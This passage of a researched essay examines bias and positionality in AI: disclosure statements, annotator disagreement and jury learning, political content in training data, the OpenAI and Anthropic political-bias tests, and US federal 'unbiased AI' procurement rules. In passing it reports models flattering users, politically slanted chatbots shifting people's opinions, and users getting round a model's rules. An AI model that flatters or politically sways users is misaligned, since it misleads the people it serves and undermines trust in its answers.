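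Labels that only identify a text as AI-generated have similar results. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about a proposed policy to a representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but did not change support for the policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the people who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages were about as persuasive as unlabelled ones. This response may be reasonable, because an AI can write a sound argument and the label does not show which way the text leans. The sycophancy experiment is stronger evidence against labels, because people in it knew what kind of bias to expect.

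Political slant may be just as hard to resist. Participants in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. The slanted models shifted people's opinions and decisions, including those of people who started on the other side. People who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who did not, while people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less influenced. The researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the slant, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit of noticing. Still, the result does not support the hope that knowing about a slant is enough to correct for it.

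Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person who makes it. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments about a fictional scientist studying bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They found some evidence that scientists who state their values seem less credible. The effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. If this is typical, developers who state a position could lose users to developers who claim to have none, even when both have made the same choices.

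### The dispute over positionality statements

Some journals now require positionality statements, and so does the computing conference ACM RESPECT, whose *AI Statement* gives the reason that all knowledge is socially situated. Pownall and Cordoba argue on the higher education site Wonkhe that the statements are relevant to all research, including quantitative research, because researchers always shape their work. Even if that is true, readers may not learn anything useful from a given statement. Reality's Last Stand, a site hostile to the practice, mocks a paper in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* whose authors disclose an education in a "predominantly Euro–American cultural context and scientific tradition". The mockery has some merit, because readers cannot tell from this disclosure which of the paper's choices another ecologist would have made differently.

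In *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023), Jukka Savolainen and colleagues make a more careful case against positionality statements. They argue that researchers cannot give a credible account of their own position because that position also shapes the account. Programmers can't disclose an assumption they have never noticed. The engineers who built Cyc could have accurately described themselves as white, middle-class American men without realising that their entry about speeding tickets depended on that background.

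Defenders of disclosure concede much of this. *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections* says that its researchers are "certainly" blind to many of their own biases, but that researchers should still try to reflect on how biases affect what they see. An incomplete list of biases can be useful if it leads to a check. In a study of teenagers and AI, an assistant who did not know the two researchers' hypotheses coded the interviews independently, and two outside researchers reviewed a random tenth of the transcripts. These checks could catch mistakes that the researchers had not disclosed.

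Savolainen and colleagues also think that science corrects bias through open criticism of methods, which does not require knowing the researchers' biographies. They think publishing biographies threatens impartial assessment. Reviewers might accept a weak paper on disability because its author is disabled, or dismiss a strong one because its author is not. Standpoint theorists should share this worry, since they deny that a person's social position automatically gives them better knowledge.

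One reply is that a good statement does not treat identity as a qualification. *Good, bad, different or something else?*, a review of standards in qualitative research, quotes an African American researcher who interviewed the wives of prisoners. She did not assume that her background would give her access to them, because she was still an outsider to their group. Researchers in her position can use this kind of reflection to plan their interviews, whether or not they publish it. A statement written for readers would be safer if it named the beliefs and choices that could have affected the result and left out personal details that could not. A developer could write "we counted a post as toxic if most annotators found it offensive, and here is how the results change under a stricter rule" without mentioning anyone's race.

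This would also suit AI better because many more people shape a language model than write a paper, including web writers, filter designers, annotators, engineers and the company that writes the system prompt. Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge that people at each layer can state their own position, but that it is hard to work out the layers' combined effect. Conti and Seele's proposal would therefore have to combine programmers' accounts of themselves with tests of the finished system.

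### Contesting a choice and answering for it

Following Haraway, Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that people can contest a position but not a view from nowhere. This is partly right, since it is easier to argue with a company that says it aims for equal numbers of men and women than with one that calls its results objective. But people also contest systems whose makers deny having a position, as Gemini's critics did, if they can see what the systems produce.

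Disclosing a choice also doesn't ensure that anyone contests it. The health care industry knew that programs for choosing patients predicted costs, but this target became controversial when Obermeyer and colleagues compared one program's scores with patients' health. A datasheet might have given them the idea, but they needed patients' records to test it.

People also need some power to act on what they learn. Suppose the Austrian employment service told a woman exactly how much her sex had lowered her score. She could not go to another employment service, and unless she could appeal, knowing the figure would not get her a place on a course. At a small deliberation organised by RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that works on new forms of democracy, 32 of 33 voters agreed that communities need a real way to challenge how an AI represents their tradition and to get errors fixed. On a separate question,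 28 of 35 agreed that whoever sets an AI's values should answer to the people the AI affects. The participants do not represent the public, but they wanted corrections as well as information.

Lawmakers could attach duties to disclosure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a human impact statement, modelled partly on California's environmental law. An organisation would have to identify its preferred design and explain why it chose that design over the alternatives. The proposal also covers who is responsible for carrying out and overseeing the assessment, and it includes a substantive commitment against discrimination, so completing the form would not be enough. Under such a rule, the maker of the health care program would have had to justify predicting costs rather than illness, and a regulator could have rejected the justification.

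## Keeping the disagreement of annotators and affected people

A developer can collect labels without first settling on one standard, keep the separate judgments of people who disagree, and decide openly later how to combine them. Computer scientists who take this approach call it perspectivism.

### How a majority vote hides a minority

Suppose seven annotators from group A and three from group B judge whether a text is offensive. One from group A and all three from group B say it is. That makes four out of ten, so a majority vote records the text as inoffensive, and nobody who uses the dataset can tell that group B was unanimous. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight instead, the score is the average of 1/7 and 3/3, about 57%, and the text counts as offensive.

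The second result is no more neutral than the first. A headcount gives every annotator the same say, while weighting the groups equally gives each member of group B as much say as 2⅓ members of group A. If w is the weight of group B's opinion, the score is w + (1 − w)/7, which passes one half when w is above 5/12, or about 42%. A developer might choose a weight above 42% because the text is about group B, or a weight of 5% because group B makes up 5% of the population. She could also keep the headcount and lower the threshold for removal to 40% of annotators, which would remove this text too.

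Keeping every label doesn't by itself protect the minority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) points out that a model trained to give one answer per text makes the fewest mistakes by agreeing with the largest group. It cites earlier research on a toxic comment detector whose AUC, the chance that it scores a toxic comment above a harmless one, was 0.95 by the usual method and 0.73 once the researchers took account of annotators outside the majority.

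### Simulated juries

Some researchers train a model to predict what proportion of annotators would call a text toxic. Users then know how many people would object but not who they are. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues propose, also shows who would object. The model learns each annotator's habits from her past labels, much as a film website predicts what a viewer will like. A moderator then specifies a jury of twelve, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The program picks annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

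The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The annotators in the original dataset were 74% white. The juries had 2.9 times their proportion of non-white members and 31.5 times their proportion of non-binary members. Ten moderators said they had favoured groups that the sample comments attacked. On average, a jury disagreed with a standard classifier about 14% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for other comments.

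Some of these changes may come from the new model's better predictions rather than from who was on the jury. Its typical error in predicting the average rating of the dataset's own annotators was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, so it would probably have changed some decisions even with the original mix of people. The changed decisions are also not necessarily better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that others can object to it, as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes a juror.

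The jurors are also only predictions of what people would say, and these predictions may be least accurate for the people the method is supposed to help. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The more often an annotator disagreed with others who had rated the same texts, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that annotator's ratings. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error of the predictions rose by 0.025, where 1 is the square of the whole rating scale. The pattern held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no detectable difference, so collecting more from dissenters may not solve the problem. However, the study is correlational, and careless annotators could account for part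 of the result, because their ratings would be both unusual and hard to predict.

### Datasets that record who judged what

All of this requires a dataset that links each judgment to a person. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Google built to study the safety of chatbots. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Most such datasets have three to five ratings per conversation, but here 123 Americans rated every one, and the dataset includes each person's gender, ethnicity and age group. Google's own safety experts also rated the conversations. They disagreed with the majority on 34% of them, and on 30% of all conversations they saw a danger where the majority did not. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the experts noticed risks that other people missed or applied a company policy that other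 people don't share.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models available in late 2023 and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

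Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, the American sample as a whole appeared to do at least as well as when the 100 were representative, but its non-white members did worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when Americans compared it with up to three others.

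Annotators can express a disagreement only if the answers they see differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers a model offers are secular, the annotators' choices can't reveal this difference, however varied the annotators are.

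To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They offered people answers selected to differ in values, such as traditional versus secular, and found that preferences varied widely in every country. They then put the same questions to 21 language models. The models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values.

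Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. The technique widens the range of disagreement that a dataset can record, but somebody still has to decide which differences to look for. The answers offered in the survey varied along four dimensions of values from earlier research, so people who differ in other ways might not have found an answer that suited them.

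### Asking annotators to reflect

These datasets attach the same personal details to every judgment a person makes, although her age might affect one judgment and her religion another. For *Label from Somewhere*, published in January 2026, Anne Arzberger and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked 30 crowd workers which aspects of their lives had mattered to their judgments. The workers first stated their ethnicity, their gender and whether they had a disability. Next they noted how each of these had helped or hindered them, for example at school or work. Finally they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They marked the passages that had influenced them, linked each passage to one or more aspects of their identity, and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average, though one worker needed 67. Five workers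 also gave hour-long interviews.

One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman, because it mentioned a male-dominated executive team. She objected to the beauty advertisement as a Black person, because she thought it treated darker skin as inferior. Her demographic record would have been the same for both judgments. Another worker drew on her psychological difficulties, which a standard form would not have covered. A man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring said he could easily imagine how it would feel.

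The reflections sometimes conflicted with the ratings. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its request for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. The identity labels were also unreliable. The same woman wrote mainly about people too poor to buy luxury products, but attached "gender" to the passage.

This is good evidence that demographic details leave out a lot of what annotators have in mind. It's weaker evidence that identity shaped their judgments, because the researchers told them to look for a connection and filled the texts with cues about discrimination. There was also no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting. The researchers didn't train a model on the results, so nobody knows yet whether the explanations would improve one.

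The task upset some workers. One man became emotional when he remembered his childhood efforts to fit in, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable until she learned that the recruitment platform would not share her answers. Some workers wrote almost nothing, and one explanation was just the word "Women". The researchers interpret this as a decision to hold back, but it could equally be haste, since crowd work rewards speed. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, the 32 minutes spent judging two texts cost £4.80, and the researchers suggest that developers might reserve the method for contested or high-stakes cases.

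### Affected people and the search for bias

Annotators often don't know what system their labels will be used in, whereas the people a system makes decisions about experience its effects. In *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers need these people's help even to detect a bias. They reject the view that specialists in explainable AI, a set of methods for finding out what drives a system's decisions, can detect and interpret bias more or less by themselves.

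To illustrate that view, they trained a small hiring system on invented records of 120 applicants, which covered teamwork, experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. They then ran SHAP, a popular program that estimates how much each detail contributed to an applicant's score by varying the details and observing how the score changes. Willingness to work night shifts and experience had the largest estimated effects, while gender and race had very small ones. Specialists would probably dismiss these small effects as noise and conclude that the hiring system was fair, because similar effects appear even in a system trained on records without any such bias.

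An applicant who can't work nights because she has young children might ask whether the job requires night work. If it doesn't, the company is turning away carers for no good reason, and most of them may be women. SHAP shows that night shifts affect the score, but not whether they should.

Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that, in practice, only the active involvement of a diverse group can provide the understanding needed to detect bias. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the health care program by comparing its scores with hospital records. But they had to think of comparing costs with illness, and patients who had struggled to get treatment might have suggested that comparison years earlier.

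*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) extends the argument to questions that have a right answer. In its example, an evaluator knows of datasets that would identify a person if combined with a chatbot's output, so she notices that the output threatens that person's privacy. Her colleagues have never heard of those datasets and outvote her. The majority is wrong about a matter of fact, and a developer who discards her vote loses the warning about the privacy risk.

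They give several reasons why disagreement can improve a group's judgment. People with different backgrounds bring different information, and they are more likely to share it when they don't assume that everyone thinks as they do. Someone who faces an objection has to give reasons, and each side looks harder for flaws in the other's case than in its own. Research they cite found that groups whose members disagree do better at some logic puzzles for this reason. A dispute is also evidence about reliability, so a company that learns its annotators were divided over a certain kind of post should trust its model less on such posts.

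Most of these benefits depend on people hearing one another's reasons, which they can't do if each annotator works alone and a program counts the votes. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore want annotators to explain their judgments and, where possible, respond to each other, much as Longino's norms require of scientists. Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so they suggest arranging it only where hearing another view is likely to be most useful. A company could, for instance, have two annotators exchange reasons only when their labels conflict.

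### Who speaks for a group

The calculation with groups A and B treats group B as if it had a single opinion. Its members agreed in that example, but often they won't. Gordon and colleagues model individuals for this reason, and their program shows how much the members of a group differ. Moderators still fill the jury seats by gender, race and politics, which may be poor guides to what a juror thinks. Sap and colleagues found that Americans' beliefs about race predicted their labels for anti-Black posts much better than their own race did. In DICES, which ethnic group agreed most among itself depends on the measure. It was Latino raters by one measure and white raters by two others.

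Fazelpour and Fleisher make a similar point using standpoint theory. A group has to achieve a standpoint, so hiring more annotators from the group does not guarantee that any of them has it. A company that relies on the number of annotators it hires may miss the standpoint it wanted and still believe it has been inclusive. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, advocacy groups and other organisations whose members have thought about the problem together.

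The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò discusses a difficulty with that advice in *Elite Capture* (2022). Elite capture happens when the better-off members of a group take control of benefits or attention meant for all of it. Táíwò warns against simply deferring to whichever members of a marginalised group are in the room, because the people who get there usually have advantages the others lack. A company designing software for a benefits office might consult a disability charity and hear from graduates who have never had to live on benefits. They could be excellent advocates and still not know which question on the form makes claimants give up.

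Wider recruitment reduces this problem but does not remove it. PRISM reached far more countries than most datasets, yet all its participants spoke English and did paid tasks online. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin", since the people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits from it. They also don't decide what happens to their answers, so a company could consult them and then ignore what they said.

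### Mistakes and final decisions

Some disagreement is just error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These are sensible warning signs, but a rater who sincerely thought all the conversations were safe would also have given them the same label. The researchers say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences from noise. Asking for explanations can help, since an annotator who calls a post a threat because she misread a word will often reveal the mistake when she gives her reason.

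Errors matter more when a developer gives extra weight to a small group. Suppose one of the three annotators from group B meant to call the text inoffensive but pressed the wrong button. With the groups weighted equally, the corrected score is the average of 1/7 and 2/3, about 40%, so the mistake reversed the decision. Counting every annotator equally would have given the same verdict with or without the mistake. The remedy is to recruit more people from group B, which costs money and may be difficult if the group is small.

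Even sincere and well-informed views don't all deserve the same influence. Fazelpour and Fleisher deny that every minority position is worth preserving. They suggest that a system that shows users several views should give equal space to equally justified ones, but should present views in proportion to their support where there is a justified consensus. Otherwise a few people with a poorly justified view could get half the space. A developer who follows this advice has to judge which views are justified, and people will disagree about that too.

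Many products must also give a single answer. A chatbot can describe a dispute or answer different users differently, but a platform either leaves a comment up for everyone or takes it down. Gordon and colleagues worry that companies might use simulated juries to avoid blame for such decisions. A company could tell a user that the jury had ruled against her, even though the company chose the jury, set the threshold and decided which comments went to the jury.

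The separate judgments are still useful after the decision because the platform can use them to explain what would have changed it. If a member of group B complained that the offensive text was still online, the platform could tell her that her group had 30% of the weight, based on its headcount, and that it would have removed the text if that weight had been above 42%. She would then know what to argue for, though she would still need to reach someone with the authority to change the weights.

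## Language models and the claim to political neutrality

When a platform removes comments, people can compare each decision with the rule the platform chose. A general-purpose language model mostly converses instead of making such decisions. If someone asks it whether a country should admit more immigrants, no outside evidence, such as a census, a biopsy or a record of later success, can show what an unbiased answer would be. Developers still present their models as politically neutral, and since 2025 the US government has demanded neutrality from the models it buys.

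People discuss politics with these models fairly often. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The figure was about 10% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of the conversations in the earlier sample. But they were much more likely to want help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where they presumably had fewer sources of information.

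### Nowhere and everywhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues describe three answers to the question of where a model speaks from. The developers' answer is in effect "nowhere", the ideal Haraway attacked. They treat a model as an even-handed instrument with no position of its own, apart from some bias that engineers can reduce. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

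The second answer, "everywhere", comes from Neuman (2026) in *Justice After Identity*. He starts from a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or religion. Rawls hoped to reach impartiality by subtracting identities. Nobody can fully set their identity aside, since a rich man who imagines not knowing his income still has a rich man's experience. A language model has no income, childhood or citizenship, but it has learned from descriptions of a vast range of lives. Neuman suggests that it might approach impartiality by adding identities together.

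Even a model with no identity or interests of its own would need a rule for deciding what is fair. Neuman notes that John Harsanyi used a thought experiment similar to Rawls's and reached a different conclusion. Suppose one policy would give nine people in a society of ten a wellbeing of 10 and the tenth a wellbeing of 2, while another would give everyone 8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten can expect (9 × 10 + 2)/10 = 9.2 from the first policy and 8 from the second. Harsanyi's chooser would take the first because it has the higher expected wellbeing, while Rawls's would take the second because it is better for the worst off.

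Neuman also admits that a model could look impartial for several reasons. It might actually ignore who benefits and protect the worst off, as Rawls wanted. Or it might average the opinions in its training text, repeat the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or use the inclusive vocabulary that its developers rewarded. He proposes experiments to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could describe invented groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, give each an income and a level of health, and ask the model to choose a policy. They could then attach familiar labels, such as Black or Christian, to the same facts. If the choice changed, the model would be responding to the labels. Researchers could also describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the poorest, and test whether the model still favored the group it usually treats as disadvantaged.

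The paper's abstract mentions data comparing human and model judgments, but the draft reports no results, so the thesis remains a hypothesis. Neuman concedes that the training text is not a democratic sample of human experience, and that anyone who adds missing voices has to decide how much weight to give them. He also thinks that models' apparent detachment could disappear if they become agents with long-term goals, because they would then have something to gain or lose. He wants models to advise people, not replace them, so in his view a government can't consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.

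### Somewhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a model's output reflects a particular position. Even if human writing as a whole contained every point of view, a model is trained on a selection that particular people have filtered, and a particular company then tunes the model. They would therefore replace the word "bias" with "positionality" and ask where an answer comes from instead of whether it is biased. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for judging a hiring program, but they argue that open conversation usually has no decision to audit and no outside standard.

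Murray-Rust and colleagues are concerned that people treat a language model's text as speech and believe it more than they should. They do not claim that a model is a person or has lived experience. Standpoint theorists wrote mainly about people whom others believed too little, and Murray-Rust and colleagues consider the objection that they have taken an idea developed by and for marginalised people and applied it to corporate products. They reply that they are using it to criticise the authority those products gain by appearing neutral.

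They describe a model's position as building up in layers. At each layer, they distinguish between the makers' position, the behaviour the makers intend and the behaviour that results. The table gives examples.

| Layer | Whose position matters | Intended behaviour | Actual behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | People who choose the sources and filters | Rules on what to include | C4's filter, meant for harmful text, also removed much African American English |
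| Tuning | Annotators and safety teams | Specifications such as Claude's constitution | The model may flatter users or depart from the specification |
| System prompt | Product teams and their clients | An identity, values and a style | The model's earlier leanings can persist beneath an assigned persona |
| Application | Interface designers | Cues about how to read the answers | A confident presentation makes people rely on answers more, whether or not they are accurate |
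| Conversation | The user | A stance or role that the user requests | Answers drift, or the user gets round the model's rules |

Each layer inherits material from the one before, which its makers often try to suppress. They can change a system prompt quickly, but the corpus is fixed before training begins. Some developers openly choose a position at the start. Te Hiku Media's Māori language models use a corpus that the Māori community governs as its own treasure, and GPT-NL's makers chose their data to give a European viewpoint.

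Separating intended from actual behaviour is useful because a developer can sincerely aim for neutrality and fail to achieve it. But users can supply a standard in general conversation, so the claim that nothing does is too strong. Someone who asks for the voter registration deadline supplies one, since the date is either right or wrong, as does someone who asks for two equally persuasive speeches on opposite sides. If a model gives the wrong deadline, knowing which layer the mistake came from may help an engineer fix it, but the voter mainly needs to know that the date is wrong.

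### Politics in the training data

If a model's political position begins in its training data, that data should contain political differences. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data behind three models with published training sets (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. At least 93% of each dataset was neutral. Four of the datasets came from pre-training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. In these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The other two came from OLMo 3's post-training, when developers teach the model how to respond to users. They contained a smaller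 proportion of political text, but the ratios were higher, at about 6.3 and 4.5 to one.

The classifiers may have understated the difference, because in a test on news articles they identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Whether the ratios amount to bias depends on the standard, which could be an equal split or the parties' shares of the vote. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend an equal split.

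They then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as social welfare and migration. For each issue they calculated the stance of the documents as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. If 300 documents support more welfare and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, with different wordings and instructions, and collected 30 answers to each version.

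Across pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation between the two stances was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was at least 0.91 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. The pre-training text therefore seems to set the direction of the model's opinions, and later tuning mostly strengthens them. Pythia had the weakest correlation, 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

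These correlations are less precise than they look because each rests on only eight issues. Falcon 2's is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. The pre-training datasets' stances are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that changing the data would change a model's stance. Still, their results make it hard to believe that a model acquires a political leaning only when a company tunes it.

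The wording of a question can also change a model's answer a great deal. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Bartol Bućan and colleagues in which the framing of the question explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views. That share depends on which framings researchers try, since asking a model to answer first as a Marxist and then as a libertarian will produce more variation than swapping a few words. The remaining 10% therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's politics is its own. Still, the finding means that a single score on such a questionnaire is a poor guide to the answers a particular user will get.

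### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics taken from American party platforms and cultural disputes. The wording of the five versions ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question is why the military isn't protecting the border when the country "is being invaded".

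The researchers also wrote reference answers that followed OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. A version of GPT-5 then graded the tested models' answers, using detailed instructions that the researchers had checked against the reference answers. The grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying it;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
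- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for only one;
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the reference answers scored above zero. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

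OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If political responses were 5.75% of the total, the same as the share of political conversations with Claude, up to about 0.17% of them, or one in 575, could show signs of bias. That would still be a low rate, but it relies on the company's own definition of a fault. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the research does not match the company's talk of objectivity. This is fair, because most of the five faults concern how the model treats the user and presents opinions, and a model could avoid them all and still get its facts wrong.

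Anthropic published a different test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political sides. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health care policy and the other for one in favour of a Republican policy. A Claude model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair counts against the model being tested. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

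In Anthropic's evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models ranked differently on acknowledging opposing views, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers. Llama 4 did so in 31%, more often than Gemini or GPT-5. The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it had found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

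Anthropic checked whether the results depended on the grader. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 92% of cases, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but models trained on similar text could still share a political slant.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as equal treatment.

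Even-handedness scores have since risen. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

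The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, also ran 36 pairs. A grader from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 98%, so the test is too small to check a figure as precise as 99%. But it suggests that the high scores don't come only from Anthropic's models grading one another.

### The standards behind the tests

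Anthropic's main measure assumes that an unbiased model gives both sides equally good help, while OpenAI's test assumes that it behaves as the Model Spec describes. These standards can conflict. A model that agreed with every user's politics could be perfectly even-handed by Anthropic's measure, because it would flatter the left and the right equally, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying users' views.

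Both companies drew their topics mainly from American politics, so a model could pass while neglecting opinions that neither major party holds. OpenAI says that early results suggest the five faults it tests for also apply in other regions, but that would not make American topics important elsewhere. The standard also changes with the parties' positions. If one party adopted a policy it had rejected the year before, a balanced answer might have to give that policy half its space, even though the evidence for it had not changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its test does not account for future changes like this and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it.

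Someone also has to decide which disputes deserve balance. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI wants fair coverage of "legitimate" viewpoints. An accurate account of the evidence on vaccine safety will disappoint some voters, but neither company would want a model to balance it with falsehoods. Deciding when a moral question is settled is harder. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions give outsiders some influence, but the company still writes the Model Spec.

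### The American rules on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order is meant to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and it includes diversity, equity and inclusion among these, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

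In December, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which restate the order's two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

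Agencies must ask sellers for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. One example of such a test in the guidance uses pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic uses. Sellers may also have to disclose changes they made to comply with another government's rules. But agencies should avoid requiring sellers to reveal a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The rules do not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable.

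Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to carry out the guidance, which describes the two principles as ones agencies must enforce when they buy language models. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the guidance significant because the federal government buys so much, but relatively limited because it does not ban any particular model. Agencies can still enforce it by ending a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. Lawfare rightly criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves. Its complaint that existing contracts get a "free pass" is overstated, because agencies should add the requirements to those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend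 one.

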